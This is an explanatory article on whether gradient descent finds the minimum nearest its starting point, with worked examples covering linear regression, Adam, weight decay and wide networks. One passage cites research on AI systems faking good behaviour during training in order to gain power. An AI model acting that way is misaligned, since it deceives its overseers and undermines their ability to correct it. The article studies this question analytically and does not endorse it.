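# Does gradient descent find the nearest minimum? The evidence, and what it means for distance-based estimates of training

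## What the claim says and how distance is used to estimate training

A machine-learning model is a formula that turns an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which output each input produces. A simple statistical model may have two parameters, and a large language model has billions. The values of all the parameters form a parameter vector, which is a single point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Training a model means moving that point to a position where the model produces better outputs.

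The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples, so a lower loss is better. When the outputs are numbers, the usual loss is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the correct answers. A squared error of zero means that the model reproduces every training answer exactly.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the direction opposite to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θₜ is the parameter vector after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the variant commonly used, computes each gradient from a random subset of the examples.

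Gradient descent starts from an initial parameter vector, θ₀. For a new model, θ₀ is usually random. In fine-tuning, it is the parameter vector of an already trained model, which the developer trains further on new examples, for instance to make a general language model better at chemistry questions.

### A line of equally good solutions

In classical statistical theory, a model should have fewer parameters than training examples, so that it cannot fit the noise in the data along with the pattern. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, point out that developers often train deep neural networks with more parameters than examples. Such a model is overparameterized, and its training loss may have infinitely many lowest points. Fine-tuning a language model with billions of parameters on a few thousand examples is an extreme case.

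For example, suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second. Its only training example has input (1, 2) and correct answer 5. Any pair of parameters with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 then has zero loss. Plotted with w₁ and w₂ as the axes, these pairs form a straight line through (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). That line is the solution set, meaning all the parameter settings that reach the lowest possible training loss.

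All points on the line fit the training example equally well, but they can give different outputs for new inputs. For the input (1, 0), the setting (1, 2) produces 1 and the setting (5, 0) produces 5. In large networks the differences can be severe. Montúfar (2024), in the lecture slides *Deep Learning*, notes that neural networks can fit even random labels and that most of the settings that fit the training data perfectly do badly on new data. Trained networks nevertheless often do well on new data, so something other than the loss must be making training favour some solutions over others. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of the training algorithm. It depends on the algorithm, the step size, the starting point and the form of the model.

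One proposed description of the bias is the nearest-minimum claim, which states that gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point. Closeness here is measured by Euclidean distance, also called L2 distance, which extends ordinary straight-line distance to many dimensions. The distance between two parameter vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each parameter. If training in the two-parameter example starts at (0, 0), the solution (5, 0) is 5 units away, (3, 1) is about 3.16 units away and (1, 2) is about 2.24 units away. No point on the line is closer than (1, 2), so according to the claim, gradient descent ends there. The claim has been proved for linear models such as this one. It is of wider interest because researchers hope that something similar holds for neural networks, whose outputs depend on their parameters in much more complicated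 ways.

Euclidean distance depends only on the first and last points of a training run, so a run that moves far from its starting point and then returns close to it can have a small distance. It also combines the changes in all the parameters into one number, so a change of 0.1 in each of 10,000 parameters gives the same distance, 10, as a change of 10 in a single parameter.

### Four different claims

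People who say that gradient descent "stays close to where it started" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The strict claim is that training ends at the point in the solution set closest to where it started. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) states that, for linear models, training ends at the lowest-loss setting with the smallest L2 distance from the initial parameters. This is often called "minimum-norm bias", where the norm is the length of the parameter vector. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that the name arose because training in these analyses usually starts at zero, where a vector's length is its distance from the start. From any other start the two differ, and the strict claim concerns distance from the start.

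A looser claim is that training ends at a solution no farther from the starting point than c times d, where d is the distance to the closest solution and c is some number. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove this for certain nonlinear models, under conditions covered in the discussion of wide networks. When c is 1, this is the strict claim. When c is larger, it guarantees in general only that the endpoint and the nearest solution are within (c + 1) times d of each other. In the two-parameter example, a factor of 2 allows every point on the line between roughly (−2.5, 3.7) and (4.5, 0.3). The output for the new input (1, 0) could then be anything from about −2.5 to about 4.5, where the strict claim gives exactly 1. A real network has many more directions in which the solutions can differ.

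The valley claim is about the shape of the loss and doesn't involve measuring distance. If the loss is the height of a landscape, a valley is a region of low ground that one can cross without climbing a ridge, and the claim is that training ends in the valley where it began. One common test is to draw a straight line in parameter space between two trained models and check whether performance collapses for the models along it. If it doesn't, the two are "linearly connected". Two models can be close together with a ridge between them, or far apart on the same valley floor. In the example where the minima form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the valley floor is infinitely long, so the valley claim is true wherever training ends and doesn't help find the endpoint. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues), a study of how to make models forget particular training examples, accordingly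 treats L2 distance and linear connectivity as separate diagnostics.

Finally, the endpoint may be nearest under some measure other than Euclidean distance. Suppose that one adds up the absolute changes in the parameters without squaring them. The closest solution to (0, 0) is then (0, 2.5), at a distance of 2.5, while (1, 2) is at a distance of 3. A whole family of alternatives comes from the Bregman divergence, a measure of separation that one can build from any suitable convex (bowl-shaped) function φ:

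D(w, w₀) = φ(w) − φ(w₀) − ∇φ(w₀)·(w − w₀)

The Bregman divergence is the difference between φ(w) and the value that a linear approximation of φ around w₀ gives at w. If φ is half the squared length of w, the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance between w and w₀. Other choices of φ give other geometries, and so other nearest solutions. Rewriting a model in different coordinates can also change which solution gradient descent reaches, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Euclidean result as special to the linear setting.

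Some measures compare models' outputs instead of their parameters. One is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers use it to compare a model's outputs before and after training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes a nearest-solution claim about reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn reward. It argues that, among the ways of solving a new task, this kind of training favours the one closest in KL divergence to the original model. Models that are close in outputs need not be close in weights. For example, swapping two internal units of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs.

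This last version of the claim, "nearest under some measure", has almost no content unless the measure is fixed in advance or follows from the training algorithm. For any point on the line in the two-parameter example, some stretching of the plane makes that point the nearest to (0, 0).

### Predicting forwards and reading backwards

People use distance to estimate training in two ways. The forward use predicts what a model would be like after training on certain data, either before a training run or in place of one. The prediction is the parameter setting closest to the starting point among those that fit the data.

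Influence functions are a family of methods for estimating how a model would change if one training example had counted for more or less, and they have a modern form of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the target as the parameters that minimise a new training objective "while staying close to the original parameters". In practice, a proximal term keeps them close by penalising distance from the original parameters. The forward use also occurs without any calculation. Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power examines an argument about the "nearest max-reward goal". According to this argument, training would push a model towards whichever highly rewarded goal is closest to the goals it already has. Carlsmith devotes a subsection to which model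 counts as nearest.

The backward use of distance comes after training. Researchers measure how far the weights moved and use that distance to estimate how much effect training had or how long its effects will last. For example, models that have apparently "unlearned" something can recover it after a little further training, and Siddiqui and colleagues hypothesize that this happens when unlearning has not moved the model far enough from its original weights. Shenfeld and colleagues consider the size of the weight change as one candidate predictor of how much a model forgets during fine-tuning.

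These uses depend on different assumptions. The forward use works only if the search for a nearby solution picks out the right one. The strict claim would be enough if training runs long enough to reach the solution set and the forecaster measures from the correct starting point. A claim about another measure would work equally well if the forecaster knew which measure to use. The factor claim gives only a region, so the forecast is reliable only to the extent that the solutions in that region agree. The valley claim on its own helps the forecaster very little.

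A forecast can still be useful when it gets the parameters wrong, because most forecasters care about behaviour. In the two-parameter example, every solution produces the output 10 for the input (2, 4), so a forecaster interested only in that input could choose any point on the line. For the input (1, 0), the output depends on which point they choose. A test of the forward use should therefore compare the forecast with a real training run on the behaviour at issue, rather than rely on a small gap between the two sets of weights.

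The backward use requires larger distances to go with larger effects across the runs being compared. It doesn't have to identify which solution training will reach, because the run has already produced one. The runs may differ in training method, step size, data and model, and any of these could change the distance without changing the effect. For example, if every weight changes by the same amount, a model with four times as many parameters moves twice as far. The effect must also be defined separately from distance, for instance as the drop in accuracy on older tasks or the amount of deleted knowledge that returns after further training. To justify the backward use, we would need a set of runs in which distance and effect rise together, preferably including runs by methods that weren't used to find the relationship.

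The nearest-minimum claim, even if true, does not justify using distance to estimate how much a model had to change in training. The claim ranks the solutions to one training problem. If training always ends at the closest one, the distance it covers is the smallest movement that could have fitted the data. Estimating training from distance also requires comparing the results of different training problems, and the claim does not justify that comparison.

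Even when two fine-tuning runs both end exactly at the nearest solution, the one that moves further can disturb an old skill less. For example, suppose earlier training left a linear model with weights (1, 2), and its output of 2 for the input (0, 1) represents an old skill. One developer fine-tunes the model to output 5 for the input (1, 0). The nearest solution is (5, 2), at a distance of 4, and the output for (0, 1) is still 2. Another developer fine-tunes the same original model to output 5 for the input (1, 1). The nearest solution is (2, 3), at a distance of about 1.4, but the output for (0, 1) rises to 3.

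The direction of the movement made the difference. The effect of a small change in the weights depends on how sensitive each output is to each weight. The Jacobian, a table of those sensitivities, relates changes in the weights to changes in the outputs. If the sensitivities have a known upper limit, a small distance guarantees a small change in the outputs, but a large distance doesn't guarantee a large change. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding objection to using distance to measure unlearning. Distance measures how far the weights moved but not which weights moved, so random damage to a model can register as a large and apparently thorough change.

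The backward use also doesn't depend on the nearest-minimum claim being true. Siddiqui and colleagues designed one of their unlearning methods to push the weights as far as possible from the original model while preserving performance on the remaining data. Nobody would expect such a run to end at the nearest solution, but the distance it covers could still predict how well the unlearning lasts.

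## Linear regression, where the claim is exactly true

In linear regression, a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the parameters θ are the weights. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs and let y be the list of correct answers. The loss is half the squared error, L(θ) = ½‖Xθ − y‖². In an overparameterized model that can fit the data, the solution set is every θ with Xθ = y, and gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point.

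The training example from the previous section, with input (1, 2) and correct answer 5, shows why. If the two parameters are a and b, the solution set is the line a + 2b = 5. If training starts at (3, 0), the initial output is 3, which is 2 too low.

### Why the endpoint is the nearest solution

The gradient in this example is (a + 2b − 5) × (1, 2), the model's error multiplied by the training input. At (3, 0) it is (−2, −4), and gradient descent moves the opposite way, raising b twice as fast as a. The error changes during training but the input doesn't, so every later step also runs along (1, 2). With many examples the gradient is Xᵀ(Xθ − y), the sum of the data rows, each multiplied by the model's error on that example. Every step is a combination of the data rows, so the total movement is too.

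Movement along (1, 2) doesn't change the position in the perpendicular direction, (2, −1), so 2a − b keeps its starting value of 6 throughout training. If training reaches a solution, the endpoint must satisfy both a + 2b = 5 and 2a − b = 6. The only such point is (3.4, 0.8), which is 0.894 from the start.

No other solution can be closer. Two solutions give the same output on every training example, so the difference between them is perpendicular to every data row. It is therefore also perpendicular to the movement that training made, and Pythagoras's theorem applies: the squared distance from the start to any other solution equals the squared distance from the start to the endpoint, plus the squared distance from the endpoint to that solution. For the solution (5, 0), the sum is 0.8 + 3.2 = 4. The endpoint is the orthogonal projection of the starting point onto the solution set. When no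 data row is a combination of the others, its formula is:

θ∞ = θ₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xθ₀)

The proof requires only that each step combines data rows and that training reaches a solution. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* therefore obtains the same endpoint for any loss whose only minimum is at the correct answer. The endpoint is also the same for stochastic gradient descent, because a gradient computed from some of the examples still combines data rows. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, doesn't change the endpoint either. The paper states this for a start at zero, but it holds for any start, because all parameters can be measured from the starting point. The proof doesn't cover the logistic loss, common in classification, when the classes are separable, because the loss then has no minimum at finite weights.

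### Step size and path length

For plain gradient descent on this problem, the step size determines whether training converges, but not which point it converges to. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, where 5 is the squared length of (1, 2). With η = 0.1, the error halves at each step, and training passes through (3.2, 0.4) and (3.3, 0.6) on its way to (3.4, 0.8). With η = 0.2, it gets there in one step. With η = 0.3, it crosses the line on each step and lands closer to it each time. With η = 0.4, it jumps between (3, 0) and (3.8, 1.6) forever, and with any larger η it diverges.

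Gradient descent converges from every start if η is below 2/β², where β is the largest singular value of X. (The singular values are the amounts by which X stretches vectors in different directions.) *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) uses step sizes up to half this limit, which prevents overshooting. At half the limit, each step shrinks the distance to the endpoint by at least a fraction α²/β², where α is the smallest singular value. If β is 100 times α, that guaranteed fraction is only 1 in 10,000, so a run of ordinary length may stop well short of the nearest solution.

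Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also show that, for small enough steps, the path is at most β/α times as long as the straight line to the nearest solution. At the start, the length of the error vector is at most β times that straight-line distance, and it shrinks by at least α for every unit that training travels. Dividing the starting length by α gives the bound. With a single equation, α and β are equal and the path is straight. The bound doesn't hold for large steps. With η = 0.3 in the example, training travels three times the straight-line distance, although it ends at the same point.

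### Rescaling the gradient

Suppose the data, the loss and the starting point stay the same, but the optimizer multiplies the first coordinate of every gradient by 4 and the second by 1. Each step now runs along (4, 2) instead of (1, 2), and training ends at (4, 0.5), a distance of 1.118 from the start.

A fixed rescaling of this kind is the simplest preconditioner. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, give the endpoint for any fixed preconditioner P:

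θ∞ = θ₀ + PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xθ₀)

This endpoint is still the nearest solution if distance is rescaled by the factors. With the factors (4, 1), the squared distance is (change in a)²/4 + (change in b)², which is 0.5 for the endpoint (4, 0.5) and 0.68 for (3.4, 0.8).

Rewriting the model in different coordinates can have the same effect. If a developer stores a/2 as the parameter instead of a, ordinary gradient descent ends at the setting equivalent to (4, 0.5).

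Vaswani and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any solution an optimizer finds starting from zero, some fixed preconditioner would have led gradient descent to the same solution. This generalizes the earlier point that, for any solution, some stretching of the plane makes it the nearest.

### Why Adam loses the guarantee

Developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients (m) and one of recent squared gradients (v), and moves the parameter by −η m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter with consistently large gradients has a large v, which shrinks its steps, so parameters with gradients of very different sizes move by similar amounts.

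Adam can be crudely approximated by a method that moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient. From (3, 0), this method moves along (1, 1) and, if the steps shrink towards zero, ends at about (3.67, 0.67), a distance of 0.943. The quantity that stays constant is now a − b, which has nothing to do with the data. In this example, the approximation is exact if ε is zero, because the two gradients are always in the ratio 1 to 2. The values of √v are therefore in the same ratio, and dividing by them cancels the difference. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove a more general version for Adam and two related optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp. If some solution has weights of equal size with the signs of Xᵀy, all three optimizers reach it when they start at zero.

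The extra distance can be much larger than 5% when a model has more parameters. For example, if a model has 10,000 parameters and one training example, in which one input is 1 and the other 9,999 are 0.001, changing every parameter by the same amount at each step ends about nine times as far from the start as gradient descent does. Most of the extra movement is in parameters whose inputs barely affected the model's answer on the training example, but it would change the answer on a new example with large values for those inputs.

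Wilson and colleagues construct a classification problem in which one feature equals the correct label, two features are always 1, and each remaining feature occurs in only one training example. If the training data contain more positive than negative examples, gradient descent from zero classifies every new example correctly. The adaptive methods give the same weight to every feature that matters for a new example, so the two constant features outweigh the informative one and the model labels every new example positive. The nearest solution isn't always the best, however. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a task where the best decision boundary is bent. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary, and Adam learns one closer to the best.

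With one equation, the nearest-minimum claim holds for Adam if we measure distance by the largest change in any one parameter. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that equal-sized steps from zero on a single example reach the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. From (3, 0), the largest change is 0.67 at the Adam endpoint and 0.8 at (3.4, 0.8). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* shows that with several equations, a method that takes the steepest step under some norm need not end at the nearest solution under that norm, even with infinitely small steps. According to the paper, any description of AdaGrad's endpoint on the squared error probably has to include the step size.

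The endpoint also depends on the constant ε. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, study Adam without momentum or weight decay, in which each gradient coordinate g becomes g/(ε + |g|). While gradients are much larger than ε, the steps are nearly equal in size across coordinates. Once gradients are much smaller than ε, the method is nearly gradient descent. From (3, 0) with ε = 1 and very small steps, it ends at about (3.53, 0.73), between the two earlier endpoints. Larger steps change how much of the distance is covered in each phase, and Ghane and colleagues found that runs from the same start with different constant step sizes reached zero loss at different points. They also solve a related method exactly. For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 and a start at (1, 1), that method ends at (0.4 + 0.4η, −0.2 − 0.2η)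 over a range of step sizes η, while gradient descent would end at (0.4, −0.2).

They do give a weaker guarantee. Under conditions on the step size and the data, the distance between this method's endpoint and gradient descent's is at most a constant times the distance from the start to the nearest solution. This is a version of the factor claim, and the constant need not be small. It implies that when fine-tuning starts very close to a solution, the choice of optimizer can't change the endpoint much. In a test with 100 random equations and 200 parameters, the endpoint was generally closer to the Euclidean-nearest solution than to the nearest solutions under two other common norms, although for small ε the solution with the smallest maximum change was about as close.

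The guarantee fails because Adam treats each coordinate separately, and other kinds of adaptivity don't break it. Normalized gradient descent divides the whole gradient by its length, and gradient clipping shortens the whole gradient when it is too long. With both methods, each step is still a combination of the data rows, and Ghane and colleagues prove that both reach the nearest solution. Vaswani and colleagues prove the same for versions of Adam and AdaGrad that use a full matrix instead of one number per parameter, but these need too much memory and computation for large models.

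### Recent theory on Adam's implicit bias

Adam scales each coordinate separately, so its endpoint depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes in the example so that one lies along (1, 2), only that coordinate has a gradient, and equal-sized steps end at (3.4, 0.8) after all. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tests how much this matters in models whose weights are the product of two matrices. These models are not linear in their parameters, so even gradient descent has no general guarantee of finding the nearest solution, but they allow a clean comparison of optimizers. The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 low-rank matrix (one built from a few simple patterns) from too few measurements to determine it. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of step sizes. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate step sizes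 with a single shared one, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20, which suggests that coordinate-wise scaling is the main cause of Adam's higher error.

Smaller steps didn't remove the difference. On four image datasets, the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's stayed hundreds to thousands of times larger than the distance between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. Singh also trained pairs of transformers, the networks behind language models, that initially computed the same function but had internal coordinates rotated relative to each other. With gradient descent, the two copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error, but with Adam, they diverged from the first step.

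Most other theory concerns classification, where the weights can grow without limit, so researchers study their final direction. They usually find that an optimizer favours the direction with the largest margin, which is how far the least certain training example is on the correct side of the boundary, relative to the size of the weights. For linear models, that size is the Euclidean length of the weights under gradient descent and the largest single weight under Adam on the full dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) finds that the measure of size for Adam also depends on the batch size. When Adam processed one example at a time, its direction moved away from the solution based on the largest weight and closer to the Euclidean one, and the paper proves that it reaches the Euclidean one exactly for a specially structured kind of dataset.

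For deeper networks, there may be no norm that describes which solutions Adam favours. *Watch Your Step* (2026) studies homogeneous networks, in which doubling all the parameters multiplies the output by 2^L for some fixed L. It proves that no squared norm describes Adam's preference under some learning-rate schedules, including a constant rate when L is greater than 2. It also finds that Adam late in training differs significantly from the equal-steps method, so that method may be a misleading stand-in for Adam in a deep network, even though it is exact for one equation. These results concern directions in classification and don't locate the endpoint of a fine-tuning run, but they make it less likely that the nearest-minimum claim holds for Adam under some other norm.

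### Weight decay pulls towards zero

Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Its original form adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength. The penalty grows with distance from the origin, not from the point where fine-tuning starts.

With this penalty, the example has a single minimum at 5/(5 + λ) × (1, 2), wherever training starts. For a very small λ, that is almost exactly (1, 2), the solution nearest to the origin. This point is 2.83 from (3, 0), more than three times as far as the solution nearest to (3, 0). *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports that adaptive methods with such a penalty also reach the same solution regardless of starting point and step size. The penalty therefore makes the optimizers agree by sending them all to a point that doesn't depend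 on where they started.

Weight decay multiplies 2a − b, which plain gradient descent preserves, by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the weights fit the data within a few steps and then move slowly along the line. They are near (3.15, 0.87) after 10 steps and (1.86, 1.52) after 100, and they end at (0.98, 1.96). Fine-tuning typically uses much smaller values. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a λ of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, decay on its own would shrink the weights by only about 0.01%, so the pull towards zero matters much more in long training runs than in short ones.

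AdamW applies the shrinkage directly to the weights, without passing it through Adam's rescaling. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) analyse full-dataset training with learning rates that never increase but whose sum is infinite. They prove, under a mild condition on the averaging, that if AdamW converges on a convex loss, it ends at a point with the lowest loss among settings where no parameter exceeds 1/λ in size. For λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, which allows a long stretch of the line a + 2b = 5, so the theorem doesn't single out one solution. But in the example with ε = 0, Adam's steps preserve a − b and the decay shrinks it towards zero, so a converging run must end with a = b. For any λ up to 0.6, that endpoint is about (1.67, 1.67), which is 2.13 from the start.

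## Very wide neural networks, where the claim holds up to a factor

The proof for linear regression doesn't cover neural networks, because their outputs are not weighted sums of their inputs, but part of the argument still applies. Let f(θ) be the list of a model's outputs on its n training examples, y the list of targets, and J(θ) the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per parameter. The gradient of half the squared error is J(θ)ᵀ(f(θ) − y), so every step of gradient descent is a linear combination of the Jacobian's rows. In linear regression those rows are the training inputs, which never change. In a neural network they change as the parameters move, so training can leave the span of the initial rows and miss the nearest solution.

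Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) prove a version of the claim, up to a factor, for models whose Jacobian is well behaved near initialization.

### Conditions and guarantees

The first condition is that the Jacobian's singular values stay between two positive numbers, α and β:

α ≤ σ_min(J(θ)) ≤ ‖J(θ)‖ ≤ β

The upper limit means that moving the parameters a small distance changes the training outputs by at most β times that distance. The lower limit means that training can correct any pattern of errors, and that a small correction never requires moving the parameters more than 1/α times the size of the correction. A model can't meet the lower limit if it has fewer parameters than training examples or responds identically to two of its examples.

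The second condition limits how the Jacobian changes, and either of two versions is enough. In one, the Jacobians at any two points differ by at most α²/(2β). In the other, they differ by at most L times the distance between the points, for some number L. The latter version lets the Jacobian change a good deal in total, but a large L requires smaller steps.

Both conditions must hold in a ball around the starting point with radius 4‖f(θ₀) − y‖/α, where ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ is the initial misfit, the length of the list of errors that the model makes before training. Gradient descent with a step size η of at most 1/(2β²), or less if L is large, then shrinks the squared misfit by at least a fraction ηα²/2 at every step, so it reaches a solution. If θ* is the nearest solution, the endpoint θ∞ satisfies

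‖θ∞ − θ₀‖ ≤ 4(β/α)‖θ* − θ₀‖

and the whole path is no longer than this limit. With smaller steps the factor improves from 4β/α to β/α, although the guaranteed rate of convergence is then slower.

### The trade-off between misfit and distance

The proof extends the argument that limits the path length in linear regression, where the misfit falls by at least α for every unit of distance. The extension is easiest to see with infinitely small steps. If r is the list of errors, the parameters move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖ and the misfit falls at rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. The misfit lost per unit of distance is the ratio of the two, ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖, and the first condition keeps this between α and β. Training therefore runs out of misfit before it has travelled farther than ‖f(θ₀) − y‖/α:

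α‖θₜ − θ₀‖ + ‖f(θₜ) − y‖ ≤ ‖f(θ₀) − y‖

With larger steps, the Jacobian changes during each step and some of the progress is lost. The second condition limits how much is lost, and the standard version of the theorem has α/4 in place of α. The same inequality keeps training inside the ball, which matters because the conditions may fail outside it.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also prove a matching lower bound. It holds for every parameter setting in the ball, whether or not gradient descent visits it:

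β‖θ − θ₀‖ + ‖f(θ) − y‖ ≥ ‖f(θ₀) − y‖

The misfit is zero at a solution, so no solution is closer to θ₀ than ‖f(θ₀) − y‖/β. The factor β/α is the farthest distance from θ₀ that training could reach, divided by this lower bound. The proof therefore doesn't locate the nearest solution.

### A worked example

Suppose the initial misfit is 10, α is 2 and β is 20. Every solution is then at least 10/20 = 0.5 away from the start. Gradient descent stays within 4 × 10/2 = 20 of the start, or within 10/2 = 5 with the sharper constants.

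The conditions are strict. Under the first version of the second condition, the Jacobian can't change by more than 0.1 anywhere in a ball of radius 20, although its size may be as large as 20. Convergence can also be slow. At the largest permitted step size, the theorem guarantees only that the squared misfit falls by 0.25% per step, so halving the misfit could take about 550 steps.

Suppose that the model has one solution at a distance of 1 and another at a distance of 4. The theorem rules out only solutions more than 5 from the start, so gradient descent could end at either. The bound on the ratio of two distances is 10 here, or 40 with the standard constants, and it can't rank solutions whose distances differ by a smaller factor.

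The bound can be loose even when gradient descent finds the nearest solution. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that both extremes occur in linear regression, where the endpoint is always the nearest solution. In the example, the nearest solution is 0.5 away if the initial errors are all in a direction to which the outputs respond strongly, and 5 away if they are all in a direction to which the outputs respond weakly. Both problems have the same misfit, α and β, so they get the same bound despite the tenfold difference in distance.

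For stochastic gradient descent, the guarantee holds only with some probability. If the model has many parameters and the step size is small enough, training stays within ν × 10/2 of the start with a probability of at least about 1 − 4/ν. To be 90% sure, ν has to be 40, which gives a radius of 200.

### Which models meet the conditions

The factor is not needed for generalized linear models, which are nonlinear models that put a weighted sum of their inputs through a fixed increasing curve. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that gradient descent on such a model ends exactly at the nearest solution, provided that the slope of the curve stays between two positive limits. The rows of the model's Jacobian are the training inputs multiplied by positive numbers, so every step is still a linear combination of the training inputs.

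Their theorem for neural networks is much narrower. It covers a network with one hidden layer (one layer of internal units between the inputs and the output) and training that adjusts only the weights into that layer. It holds for any number of hidden units, but only if there are no more training examples than the network has inputs, which means at most 784 examples for images of 28 by 28 pixels. The theorem also excludes the ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, because its slope there is zero. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi acknowledge a huge gap between this result and practical use. Other researchers cover larger datasets by assuming that the network is extremely wide, with very many units in each layer. In such a network, the Jacobian hardly changes during training.

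### The lazy regime

Any smooth model has a linear approximation at its starting point:

f_lin(θ) = f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀)

This linearized model is linear in its parameters, though not in its inputs, so the result for linear regression applies to it with J(θ₀) in place of the data. Gradient descent on the linearized model ends at its nearest solution:

θ_lin = θ₀ + J₀ᵀ(J₀J₀ᵀ)⁻¹(y − f(θ₀)), where J₀ = J(θ₀)

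The paths of the original and the linearized model are always close at the beginning of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term "lazy training" for the case in which they stay close until training stops. They derive a criterion for it:

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ × C / ‖J(θ₀)‖²

Here C is the curvature of the model, or how fast its Jacobian changes as the parameters move. To remove the misfit, training has to move the parameters a distance of roughly ‖f(θ₀) − y‖/‖J‖. The Jacobian then changes by C times that distance, and κ is this change divided by the Jacobian's size. If κ is much less than 1, training is lazy.

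One way to make κ small is to multiply the model's output by a large number s. Suppose a model has one parameter w and output s(w² − 1), starts at w = 1, and has to output 3. When s is 1, κ is 1.5. The solution is w = 2, a movement of 1, while the linearized model predicts a movement of 1.5. When s is 100, κ is 0.015, the parameter has to move 0.0149, and the linearized model predicts 0.0150. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for models whose initial output is zero, the distance from the start over a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/s, and the gap between the model's path and the linearized model's path shrinks in proportion to 1/s². Almost any model, including a small one, can therefore be lazy. They attribute the laziness of wide networks more to the scale of the output than to the number of parameters.

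Width has this effect because of how developers usually scale the starting weights. Suppose a network's output is 1/√m times the sum of the contributions of its m hidden units. If every unit's contribution changes by 1/√m in the right direction, the output changes by 1. In a network with 10,000 units, each unit's weights then move by only about 0.01, too little to change what the unit responds to. The total distance is about √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, and it is about the same at any other width. If the network instead multiplies the sum by 1/m, each unit has to change by about 1, which is enough to change what it responds to. Chizat and colleagues find that wide two-layer networks become lazy with the first scaling but not the second.

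### How close a wide network gets to the linearized solution

*The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Satpathi and Srikant, 2021) proves that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units ends close to θ_lin, the solution of the linearized model nearest the starting parameters. As the width m grows, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/8) for ordinary gradient descent and m^(−1/4) for infinitely small steps. The total distance from the start doesn't shrink with width, so the gap becomes negligible by comparison and the nearest-minimum claim becomes accurate in the limit.

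The proof guarantees a result close to the limit only for extremely wide networks. The guaranteed gap shrinks as m^(−1/8), so halving it requires a network 256 times as wide. The width at which the theorem starts to apply grows with the tenth power of the number of training examples, so doubling the data multiplies that width by about 1,000, all else equal. Real networks may approach the limit at much smaller widths than the proof requires.

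In a simple case, the nearest solution also has a clear meaning in terms of the network's outputs. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) studies wide networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. It proves that training changes the network's initial function by the smoothest curve that makes it fit the data, up to an error of order m^(−1/2), where m is the number of hidden units. If the starting weights come from a uniform distribution, this curve is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials joined end to end. With other distributions, training penalizes curvature more for some inputs than for others. In experiments with up to 640 hidden units, the error shrank at the predicted rate. The theorem requires a small linear adjustment to the training data, but it lets a forecaster work out the trained function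 without training the network.

### Distance from the start in real networks

The calculation for wide networks implies that width shouldn't affect the total distance from the start. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured this distance in networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It mostly stayed the same or fell as the networks became wider, but rose slightly in some of the widest. The distance from zero, however, grows with the square root of the width, because the vector of random starting weights is longer in a wider network.

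The distance did grow with the number of training examples n, roughly as n^0.25 to n^0.4 when the labels were correct. It also grew when Nagarajan and Kolter replaced more of the labels with random ones, which forces the network to memorize. The theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi gives a reason to expect the distance to grow with the amount of data, because more examples increase the initial misfit and cannot decrease the ratio of β to α.

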